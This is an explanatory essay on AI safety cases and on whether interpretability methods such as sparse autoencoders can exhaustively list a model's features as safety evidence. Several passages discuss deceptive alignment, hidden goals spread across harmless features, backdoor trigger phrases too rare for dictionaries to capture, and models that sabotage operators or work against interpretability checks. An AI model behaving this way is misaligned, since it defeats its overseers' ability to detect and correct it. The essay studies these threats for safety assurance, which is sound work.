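# Exhaustive and sampled interpretability as evidence in AI safety cases

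## What a safety case asks for, and what can be covered inside a model

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and aircraft, and since about 2024 AI developers and government institutes have been adapting them to the largest AI models. Most of the evidence in these early cases comes from testers who give the model tasks and record what it does. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, offers another source. Researchers can use it exhaustively, by listing every internal part or every class of behaviour and showing that none is dangerous. They can also sample, by examining some parts or some behaviour and inferring the rest.

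### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. The British military standard, as quoted in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for one application in one environment. A safety case for a model likewise applies to a particular version, with particular safeguards and users, and does not certify the model as safe in general. The developer bears the burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a system is unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument to the contrary.

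A widely used notation, devised by the firm Adelard, divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that people can assess as true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". Evidence is a pointer to something like a reliability report, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose a company wants to offer a chat assistant to anyone with a free account. Its claim might be that the assistant, on the company's website and with its filters in place, gives no meaningful help to a person trying to make a biological weapon. The argument would be that every route to such a weapon includes a difficult laboratory step, and that the assistant does not get novices through it. The evidence would be a trial in which novices attempted the step with and without the assistant. Buhl and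 colleagues sketch a more ambitious safety case for a widely available model. Its top-level objective is a probability below one in ten million per year that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. To argue for this, the case lists capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the model crosses none of them. They offer the sketch as an illustration and don't claim that such a case would be sufficient.

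Both examples depend on a list being complete. If some route to the weapon avoids the difficult step, the novices' failure proves much less than the company thinks. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) summarise one rigorous method for writing safety cases. They want the writer to state, as a separate claim, that the parts into which the argument divides the problem make up the whole. They also distinguish what a piece of evidence measures from what it means. For example, "the tests found no fault" is a measurement, and the inference from it that "there is no fault" needs its own defence.

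A safety case is harder to defend for an AI system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that the engineers who developed safety cases had in mind deterministic systems built to a specification. Training sets the billions of numbers in a language model, and no document describes what each is for, as drawings do for the parts of an aircraft engine. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases so far rest mostly on the developer's failure to find a problem at release, whereas an aerospace case would rest on design decisions made throughout development. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce a safety case that nobody involved really understands. Looking inside the model is an attempt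 to recover some of the information that design documents would normally provide.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations. A list of *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space, and much of interpretability is geometry in that space. A neuron is one hidden unit of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, a standard building block of these models, and it outputs a single number for each token.

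Describing a model neuron by neuron is difficult because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In 2023 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Its researchers had more success splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, with separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that researchers take to represent one concept or one variable of the computation.

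That definition is less precise than it looks. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and used the one in which a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though they granted that this is slightly circular. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) still found no satisfying formal definition, so anyone trying to list all the features in a model has to work without one.

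A 512-dimensional space can hold 4,000 directions if they are only *nearly* at right angles to each other. At most 512 can be exactly at right angles, but the number that can be nearly so grows exponentially with the dimension. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use such overlapping directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. The overlap causes interference, since activity along one direction registers faintly along its neighbours, but the interference is low if most features are absent from most inputs.

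Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in very small networks trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. It is less certain how far superposition describes large models.

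A smaller example shows what overlap does to anyone trying to read the features back. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, store three colours in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other:

- red = (1, 0)
- green = (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Any mixture is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the amount of its colour. A dark red (one third red and nothing else) and a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue) both land on the point (1/3, 0), so the point alone doesn't determine the mixture. If at most two colours are ever present, each point corresponds to only one mixture.

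To get the colours back, one can measure how far the point extends along each direction and set negative scores to zero. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this recovers a single active feature exactly. Pure red scores 1 along its own direction and −1/2 along each of the other two, so setting the negative scores to zero leaves only red. When all three colours are equally active, their sum is (0, 0), the same as for no colour.

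The case in between deserves more attention from a safety reviewer. Mixing full red with 0.4 of green gives a point at about (0.8, 0.35), which scores 0.8 for red, −0.1 for green and −0.7 for blue. Setting the negative scores to zero leaves only red. A better method could recover the green, but this readout misses it because a stronger feature was active at the same time.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

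In the colour example the directions were known. In a trained model they are not, and researchers have to estimate them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that they train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed at OpenAI, the calculation has three steps:

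1. Encode: *a* = *E*(*x* − *b*)
2. Keep a few entries: *z* = TopK(*a*)
3. Decode: *x̂* = *Dz* + *b*

Here *x* is the list of *d* activations. The matrix *E* turns it into *n* scores, with *n* much larger than *d*. TopK keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the others to zero. The *n* columns of *D* are directions in the original space and make up the feature dictionary. The decoder adds up the *k* chosen columns in proportion to their scores. The vector *b* is a learned offset. Training adjusts *E*, *D* and *b* to make the squared distance ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² small. The difference between *x* and *x̂* is the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the dictionary does not reproduce.

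If *D* contains the three colours, *E* uses the same directions, *b* is zero and only one entry is kept, the red-and-green mixture is reconstructed as (0.8, 0). The green appears only in the error, (0, 0.35), which accounts for about 16% of the original's squared length. Someone who read only the active dictionary entries would report plain red.

Real dictionaries are larger. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million entries on activations from GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. Shi and colleagues stress that researchers choose how many entries a dictionary has, whereas the number of features in the model is unknown. A researcher can therefore calculate what percentage of the dictionary's entries has been examined, but not what percentage of the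 model's features.

### Four populations

Coverage is the share of a stated population that has been examined. Discussions of AI safety often leave the population unstated, and there are at least four candidates.

**Inputs** are everything the model might receive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, so any set of tests covers a tiny fraction of them. Dangerous inputs are not always hard to find. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a statement of research priorities, cites a competition whose participants found over 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems.

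**Internal units** are the parts that someone examines one at a time, whether neurons or learned features. This population can be finite and fully listed, which is much of its appeal. But examining a unit can mean different things. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. Near the bottom, a researcher can read a feature's value from the activations. Higher up, changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. At the top, an account of the feature predicts the results of experiments that weren't used to develop the account. A catalogue could therefore cover every unit at the lowest level and almost none at the highest.

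**Mechanisms** are the ways units act together. Sharkey and colleagues object that dictionaries break down the activations that enter and leave a mechanism but don't describe the mechanism itself. Suppose one feature is active when a user asks for code and another is active when the date is later than 2027. Each adds 0.6 to the score of an insecure line of code, which the model writes only if the score passes 1. An auditor who inspects the features separately finds a code detector and a date detector, and switching on either one alone doesn't produce the insecure line, because the model writes it only when both are active. Four thousand features make about 8 million pairs and over 10 billion triples. Most of those combinations do nothing of interest, but auditors have no list in advance of the ones that do.

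**Hazard classes** are kinds of harm. Feakins and colleagues use the safety engineering term "hazard" for a potential source of harm. For an AI model, the classes include help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, manipulation of users, and loss of human control. Because people write this list, it is short enough for an evaluator to cover every class in an afternoon with one question each, but it may also be missing a class. In April 2025, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to catch excessive flattery in its model GPT-4o, which went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

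Complete coverage of one population can leave another almost entirely uncovered. Recording all 512 neurons of a layer on a thousand prompts covers every unit in the layer but almost none of the possible inputs, so a neuron that reacts only to one rare phrase will look inactive if no prompt contains it. Conversely, a laptop can run a toy network with 20 yes-or-no inputs on all 1,048,576 possible combinations, which shows all of its behaviour without examining any units.

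### Exhaustive and sampled claims

An exhaustive claim covers every member of a population, such as the claim that no feature in this model serves deception. One counterexample refutes it. If auditors read 99.9% of a dictionary with 16 million entries, they leave 16,000 unread, and a single deceptive feature among those makes the claim false. The claim is also false if the auditors read a deceptive feature and misjudged it, or if the dictionary is missing one. But if the claim is true, it holds for rare cases as well as common ones, even when an attacker is looking for an exception.

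A sampled claim is also about a whole population, but it is inferred from a part and comes with a stated error. Suppose the company with the chat assistant examines 1,000 of its conversations, chosen at random, and finds nothing wrong. It can conclude that bad conversations are uncommon, but not that there are none. An assistant that misbehaves in one conversation out of 1,000 would pass this test 37% of the time, and at 10 million conversations a day it would misbehave 10,000 times daily. Statisticians would express the result as a confidence bound on the rate of bad conversations. One bad conversation next week would not refute the claim, because the bound allows for some. But the bound applies only to the population sampled, and ordinary users' conversations are a poor guide to what an attacker will type.

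Much current testing is neither random sampling nor exhaustive. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its failures, don't choose inputs at random, so their results don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. They also don't try every input, so the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst possible, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute puts it. The institute judges that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Unsuccessful attacks don't establish a claim about every input, though one successful attack can disprove it.

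Safety engineers accept both exhaustive and probabilistic claims. Bloomfield and Rushby allow for probabilistic ones, giving a failure probability below one in 10,000 as an example, and the sketch by Buhl and colleagues also uses a rate, with a threshold of one in ten million per year. Adelard's example claims include an exhaustive one: "All identified hazards are adequately managed in the hazard log". The word "identified" limits this claim to hazards that somebody has already listed, so a reviewer can check them one by one.

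People would like to make a broader claim about an advanced AI model, for example that it has no hidden tendency to deceive its operators, even in situations no tester thought of. There is no ready-made list of things to check for such a claim. Enumerative safety is a proposal to create one by listing all of the model's features, then checking each. The alternative is to examine a sample of the model's internals and argue that a bounded rate of failure is low enough for the intended use. Which safety claims can each approach support?

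## The argument for checking every feature

Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, defines enumerative safety as understanding every feature in a model and checking them all for undesirable behaviour, such as deception. The idea goes back to two texts by Anthropic researchers. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues described listing all of a model's features as part of the most promising path they could see to showing that a neural network will never do certain harmful things. Eight months later, in *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) called the idea a "north star" for his team's research but said there was a significant chance it would not work.

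### Why a claim about all features

Developers would like to say that a model will never lie or manipulate its users. Olah points out that machine learning usually works with averages over a distribution of inputs. A claim about what a model will never do covers every input, including ones the distribution would rarely produce.

A model might sabotage its operators' work only if they had lost the ability to switch it off. Testers can tell the model that this has happened, but they can't safely make it true, and a capable model may notice the difference. Even a million test runs without sabotage would therefore provide little evidence of how the model would behave if its operators really couldn't switch it off.

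Features offer a way round this because there may be far fewer features than situations. If a layer has 4,000 features and each is either on or off, the layer has 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10¹²⁰⁴, but an auditor needs to read only 4,000 descriptions. If the list is complete, an untried situation can produce new combinations of features but no new features. Elhage and colleagues wanted a "universal quantifier" over the basic units of the computation, so that they could make statements that begin "for all features". They hoped it would also help with "unknown unknowns", the dangers nobody had thought to test for, because a full list "in a sense" covers the network's behaviour.

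They also considered an easier approach: understanding the model on one narrow set of inputs at a time, where superposition is less of a problem. They judged this insufficient because a useful statement about safety has to hold across all inputs, including ones unlike the training data.

### The argument in five premises

Neither text sets the argument out step by step. It seems to need at least these premises:

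1. The model's computation decomposes into features.
2. Some method finds all of them.
3. An auditor can understand each feature on its own.
4. If the model is dangerous, some single feature shows it.
5. The auditor's check of each feature is reliable.

If all five premises are true and the auditor finds no dangerous feature, the model isn't dangerous. The argument is valid, so the dispute is over the premises. Small doubts about them add up. Someone who is 90% confident in each premise, assuming the ones above it are true, should be only 59% confident in all five.

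### Whether everything passes through features

The best-known criticism is Lewis Smith's *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. He separates a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some or many features as directions, from a strong version, that they represent all or nearly all features this way. Smith thought the evidence for the weak version was good but considered the strong version much more speculative. Finding many linear features doesn't show that networks contain nothing else.

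Enumerative safety depends on the strong version and on what Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption, that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand in isolation. Together these make up the strong feature hypothesis, under which a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

Smith's main reason for doubt is that a system can know something without any part of it representing that knowledge. He takes this idea of tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program that moves its knights legally might store the rule as a feature that later steps look up. But a collection of circuits and rules of thumb might also produce legal knight moves without any part representing the rule. Smith makes a similar point about AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. If it ranks one move above another because of a search 200 moves deep, there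 may be no feature that represents the reason.

A model could also pursue a goal that no single feature represents. Many animals behave as though they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, although nothing inside them represents that aim. If a language model pursued a hidden goal this way, through thousands of separate habits, an auditor looking for the goal's feature wouldn't find one. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, so AlphaZero shows only that such computation is possible, but that possibility is still a problem for an argument that has to rule it out.

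Even where features exist, a list of the active ones may leave out how they relate. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) asks whether there is structure beyond a "bag of features", and notes that most computer programs use data structures far more complex than sets or bags. For example, "the model deceived the user" and "the user deceived the model" both involve a model, a user and deception. An auditor who saw only those three features would not know which sentence the network was representing, and the difference matters to a safety reviewer. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, which neuroscientists call binding, and say that their work does not address it.

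Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident and titled his essay "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong". He thought that far fewer interpretability researchers held the hypothesis by then. He said researchers still found sparse autoencoders useful for exploring and debugging models, but more as approximations than as a way to find the model's true variables.

### Why a longer list may not be a more complete one

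Suppose the strong hypothesis is true after all. How long would the list be? Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how many neurons, *d*, a layer needs if it is to store *m* features as directions and also let later layers read them with linear operations. If at most *k* features are active at once, they prove that:

- *d* on the order of *k*² log *m* is enough
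- *d* on the order of (*k*² / log *k*) × log(*m*/*k*) is necessary

Since *m* appears inside a logarithm, the possible number of features grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With *k* fixed, the sufficient condition implies that doubling a layer's width squares the number of features it has room for, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. Garg and colleagues read this as theoretical support for superposition. It also makes an auditor's job harder, because the size of a layer puts hardly any practical limit on how many features there are to find. However, the result concerns capacity, and a trained model may use much less than its full capacity.

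A method also has to find the features from examples. Elhage and colleagues describe dictionary learning as a search through activations collected on a sample of inputs, and sparse autoencoders work this way. If a feature is active on one token in ten billion and researchers train their dictionary on one billion tokens, there is about a 90% chance that the feature never appears in the data. Features this rare are plausible. Elhage and colleagues remark that language models know about people with only modest public profiles, including some of the paper's authors, who presumably come up much less than once in a million tokens. So a claim to have listed every feature still relies on a sample of inputs, and enumeration was supposed to avoid relying on samples.

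Researchers can make the dictionary wider, but Smith argues that extra width can make the list worse. For example, a model might represent coloured shapes using three colour features and three shape features, which form nine possible combinations, such as "red triangle". A dictionary with enough room may learn the nine combinations instead of the six features.

The training objective can reward a dictionary for learning combinations instead of the six individual features. If red and triangle are vectors of equal length at right angles, a red triangle is their sum. A dictionary of the six features needs two active entries to reproduce that sum, while a dictionary of combinations needs only one. If the autoencoder can use only one entry at a time, it loses half of the sum's squared length with the six-feature dictionary and none of it with the dictionary of combinations.

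The nine entries look fine to a person who reads them, but a dictionary of combinations can miss inputs that were absent from the training data. If that data contained no blue squares, the dictionary would have eight entries and none for a blue square, although the model would represent one with its existing features for blue and for square. The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of features. Ten properties with three possible values each need 30 features but have 59,049 combinations.

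Smith credits Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers who trained the 16-million-entry dictionary for GPT-4, with observing that a dictionary of unlimited size could learn one entry for each data point. Reading every entry would then amount to reading the data, and an exhaustive claim about the model's units would become a sampled claim about its inputs. If there were a true set of features, one might expect a wide enough dictionary to settle on it, perhaps with a visible change in the results as the width increased. Smith said in 2024 that he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

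Lawrence Chan is more positive about such dictionaries in *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability*. His example is a network that sorts twenty pictures of red or blue eggs and cubes. One can describe a layer of this network with two features (redness and cubeness), four (one for each type of object) or twenty (one for each picture), and a dictionary might pass through all three descriptions as it widens. Chan used to think that four-feature dictionaries were useless for interpretability, but he now compares them to case analysis. Software testers often divide possible inputs into classes that they expect a program to treat alike, then test each class. If auditors could confirm that the network treats all objects of each type alike, they could examine four cases instead of every possible picture.

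That is a real gain, though it depends on the confirmation. Chan grants that if the dictionary's features aren't the ones the network uses, predictions based on them will probably not match the network's behaviour in other situations, and enumerative safety was meant for those situations.

Any method for finding features also faces a limit in principle. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, notes that most cryptographers believe a very strong form of code scrambling is possible. It could rewrite any program, including a neural network, so that no one with realistic computing power could learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If they are right, no practical method can list the features of every possible network. Ordinary training seems unlikely to scramble a network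 this thoroughly by accident, but a safety case would have to argue that it hadn't.

### Reading one feature at a time

Auditors usually interpret a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it, and sometimes at the outputs it promotes. Smith gives the example of a counter that tracks how many times a program has repeated a step. The counter has a simple and definite job, but it doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. Someone who looked only at which inputs made it large would struggle to label it. Even knowing that it was a counter would reveal little about the program's purpose, since a program that sorts a list and one that guesses passwords can use the same counter.

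A label can also hide what a feature responds to. Smith observes that saying a model recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" defers the explanation, because a feature that responds to the letters of the Arabic alphabet is very different from one that is sensitive to grammar. Similarly, a feature labelled "deception" might respond to the word "lie", to stories about con artists, or to the model's own plan to mislead someone. Smith later described the mistake as a version of the homunculus fallacy, because if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept.

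The evidence for a label is also often weak. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Many of the neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its primary feature, so it seems to respond to a single feature if someone examines only those activations. Researchers have found similar neurons in language models.

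This could mislead an auditor. For example, a neuron might have a weight of 1 for chemistry homework and 0.2 for requests to hide something from a user, with both features ranging from 0 to 1. Requests to hide something can't push the neuron above 0.2 on their own. If the auditor reads the 20 examples that activate the neuron most in a large collection, all 20 will probably be chemistry homework.

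Smith found a related difficulty in small language models. Within one grammatical task, several dictionary features seemed to encode whether a noun was singular or plural. But when he looked at their strongest activations across the whole dataset, many appeared to represent something more specific. Neither interpretation is obviously wrong, and an auditor recording only one description per feature would have to choose between them.

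Scale makes checking every feature harder. A person reading one entry a minute would need about 130 working years to read a dictionary of 16 million entries. If the reader wrongly flagged one harmless entry in a thousand, there would be 16,000 false alarms to investigate. AI systems could do the reading, but Olah worries about relying on AI to audit the safety of AI. He thinks there are probably ways around this problem of trust, but that many of them would make interpretability fail in the same circumstances as other safety methods.

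Finally, the model might work against the check. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a write-up of a conversation with him, describes an earlier form of the proposal in which developers would inspect a model before deployment and start again if it had learned the wrong thing. The write-up limits this proposal to cases where the AI is not actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools. Developers could create the problem themselves by retraining a model until no feature looked suspicious, since this would partly select for models whose problems the check misses.

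### Harmless parts that act together

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), disputes that danger would be visible in a feature at all. If an auditor finds a feature that responds to pictures of guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be able to recognise a gun. Segerie compares features to atoms, whose individual danger is a poor guide to the danger of what they make up.

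Segerie argues that the properties worth worrying about are high-level abilities such as hacking or situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. Situational awareness probably draws on features for the date, the location and the user's current needs. Each of these features is harmless, and a model without them would be worse at its job. *Critiques of Interpretability*, part of a textbook from CeSIA, the French AI safety centre that Segerie co-founded, makes the same point. Segerie has since grown more optimistic about finding features, but he still finds it unclear how to build a safety argument from them.

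One objection is that harmless models also contain features for guns, fraud and lying. If so, an auditor who rejects every model with such a feature will reject every model that has learned much about the world, which makes the check useless but doesn't make the argument unsound. The other objection is that a dangerous model can consist entirely of features that look innocent. If that is true, the argument is unsound.

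Elhage and colleagues anticipated the first problem. In a footnote, they say that "there is no deceptive behaviour feature" isn't quite the claim they want, because a model that represents the world will have to represent unsavoury behaviour. They suggest a subtler claim, that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in circuits X, Y and Z, where a circuit is a part of the network that computes some features from earlier ones. This claim is better, but it is about mechanisms, which a list of features doesn't cover.

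A million units form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs and 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples, each a possible mechanism. A computer that checked a million combinations per second would finish the pairs in six days and the triples in about 5,300 years. Checking the pairs might not be enough. Suppose the insecure line of code from the earlier example, whose score has to pass 1, depended on three features worth 0.4 each instead of two worth 0.6. An auditor could then test every feature and every pair without seeing the insecure line appear.

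These totals would overstate the work if most pairs of features never interacted. If each of the million units interacted with only 100 others, there would be 50 million pairs to check, which is feasible. But to leave out the remaining pairs, the auditor would need evidence that they never interact on any input, which is another exhaustive claim.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* discusses almost exactly this way of checking a model. Its author, who says he isn't speaking for the whole organisation, is worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing but would pursue other aims later. He imagines a researcher who analyses a model one neuron at a time because a single neuron can't be deceptively aligned. This "extremely bad" approach would fail, he writes, because deceptive alignment lies in how the components interact. ARC would like pieces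 that are each harmless and also unable to coordinate towards a bad outcome. One way to make this precise is to require that the pieces be simple and independent of one another. Neurons aren't independent, since their behaviour is correlated. ARC is trying to find independent pieces by estimating a model's behaviour mathematically, without cataloguing its parts.

A catalogue of single features seems unlikely to meet this objection unless it also describes how the features work together.

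### What defenders can still say

The simplest defence of checking every feature is that nobody promised a finished method. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, and researchers can still use an unreachable ideal to decide what to work on. Much of the work on superposition and feature dictionaries followed from this one. This is a reasonable defence of a research programme, but a company can't cite the programme's ideal as evidence in a safety case for a model it wants to release next month.

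A second option is to look only for features related to safety, rather than list every feature. If a search turned up 300 features connected with deception, auditors could study what each one affects and test all 44,850 pairs. Smith distinguishes existence proofs from exhaustive guarantees. Someone who wants an example of worrying behaviour can use feature-finding tools even if the strong feature hypothesis is false, and one confirmed example may be enough to stop a release. But if the search finds no such example, "these are all the features connected with deception" is still an exhaustive claim. The auditors also lose the protection they hoped for against unknown unknowns, because they have to decide in advance what to look for.

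The more ambitious alternative is to look for larger structures. Olah accepts that there may be too many features for anyone to understand one by one, but he hopes they are organised in a way that makes this unnecessary, just as a person can understand a large database without reading every entry. He points to feature families, which are groups of similar features that differ along some variable. His team's earlier work on language models found neurons that each seemed to respond to a particular token in a particular language. A family covering 1,000 tokens in 20 languages would have 20,000 members, but a researcher could describe it with one rule and two variables.

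An auditor who reads 50 members of a feature family and trusts the rule for the other 19,950 is sampling, unless the auditor can confirm from the weights that the rule holds for all of them. Olah reports that in vision models the circuits behind a family often follow the same pattern as its features, so this kind of confirmation may be possible. Most of his examples come from vision models because superposition makes similar structure much harder to find in language models. Researchers would have to undo the superposition first, so they need a dictionary of features that captures most of what the model is doing, even if they never intend to read all of it.

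## How much of a model feature dictionaries cover

Since the number of features in a model is unknown, researchers test a dictionary's completeness indirectly. They check whether the dictionary has entries for things the model evidently has information about, or they measure how much worse the model performs when its activations are replaced with the dictionary's reconstructions.

### Common concepts and rare ones

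The first large test used Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model that Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

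Templeton and colleagues called a dictionary entry dead if it was inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of entries were dead in their smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one, which had 4 million entries, and 65% in the largest, which had 34 million. The largest dictionary was therefore eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many live entries (12 million compared with 2.7 million). Some of the dead entries may only be rare, since an entry for something that comes up once in 100 million tokens has a 90% chance of staying inactive in a sample that size. Better training has since reduced the share of dead entries, to only 7% in the 16-million-entry dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4.

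The Anthropic team then looked for what the dictionaries were missing. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

For a more systematic test, the team took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave the model a short phrase naming it, noted the five entries most active on the last token, and had the model describe what each entry responded to. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions identified that specific concept.

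Larger dictionaries had entries for rarer concepts. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency in the data was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries. With 12 million live entries, that is a concept that appears slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live entries to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

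Suppose somebody has slipped a trigger phrase into a model's training data, and it appears once in 300 billion tokens. If the rule still held at that frequency, auditors would need a dictionary with about 300 billion live entries to have an even chance of finding one for the phrase.

A dictionary's reconstruction may contain a concept that has no entry of its own. The Anthropic researchers point out that entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But an auditor who reads entries one at a time would have to notice what the combination means, which checking single features was supposed to make unnecessary.

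The test also works only for concepts that people can name in advance. The same team found an entry that was active on many kinds of bugs in code. When they forced it to a large negative value, Sonnet predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. This is good evidence that the entry affects the model's behaviour, but not that it covers all bugs. The researchers suspected that many other features represented other kinds of error, and they had no list of errors to check against.

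### What the reconstruction leaves out

A different approach is to replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and see how much worse it predicts text. Researchers measure this by the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Many of them had reported the percentage of loss recovered:

(*L*zero − *L*dictionary) / (*L*zero − *L*model)

Here *L*model is the loss of the original model, *L*dictionary is its loss when it runs on the reconstructions, and *L*zero is its loss when every activation at that layer is set to zero. The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2% on this measure.

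Gao and colleagues thought this figure was misleading. Zeroing a whole layer damages the model so badly that even a very poor reconstruction looks good in comparison. Suppose a model's loss is 2 and zeroing raises it to 12. A dictionary that recovers 98.2% of the difference gives a loss of 2.18. If zeroing had raised the loss to 22, the same dictionary, still giving a loss of 2.18, would have recovered 99.1%.

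They proposed instead measuring how much compute it would take to train a model as good as the one running on reconstructions, which gives the figure of one tenth for GPT-4 mentioned earlier. A gap of 1.8% and a 90% reduction in training compute describe the same result. The second sounds much worse because loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small increase in loss is equivalent to a large reduction in compute.

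Even the stricter measure has a weakness for safety review, because it averages over ordinary text. If the dictionary is missing a feature that matters on one token in a million, and its absence raises the loss on that token by 5, the average loss rises by 0.000005, which is too little to show up in either measure.

Gao and colleagues found that error fell predictably as they added entries to the dictionary, but their formulas fitted the results substantially better when they included an amount of error that no number of entries would remove. They suggested that the activations might contain other kinds of structure, or noise. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

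At least some of a dictionary's error has a pattern, so it isn't all harmless noise. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark fitted a linear formula to predict a dictionary's error from the original activations. It predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Predictable error need not contain missing features, since a dictionary that shrank every activation by a tenth would also leave a perfectly predictable error. But the researchers found signs that the predictable part contained more unlearned features than the rest did. Larger dictionaries also mostly did badly on the same passages as smaller ones, which suggests that the extra entries were not being used where the errors were.

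### Training the same dictionary twice

An exhaustive list of features should come out the same each time someone makes it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares dictionaries that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Two dictionaries with 131,000 entries each, trained on the same part of Meta's Llama 3 8B model, shared only about 30% of their features. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) cites further studies that found this instability, along with theoretical work on cases where the data don't determine a unique dictionary.

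Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If each dictionary were a random sample from a fixed set of features, an overlap of 30% would mean that each had found about 30% of the set, which would contain about 437,000 features. The true number would probably be higher, because both dictionaries would tend to include the more common features. But this calculation assumes that a fixed set exists. Paulo and Belrose preferred to think of a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than an exhaustive list of the features the model really uses.

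The size of a dictionary also affects which entries it contains. In Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary, one entry represented San Francisco. The middle dictionary had two such entries and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of entries about earthquakes, while the smallest had nothing similar.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested for these two effects in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They moved entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. Others duplicated existing entries. Leask and colleagues then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary and found that many entries broke down into simpler parts. An entry for Einstein, for example,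 split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

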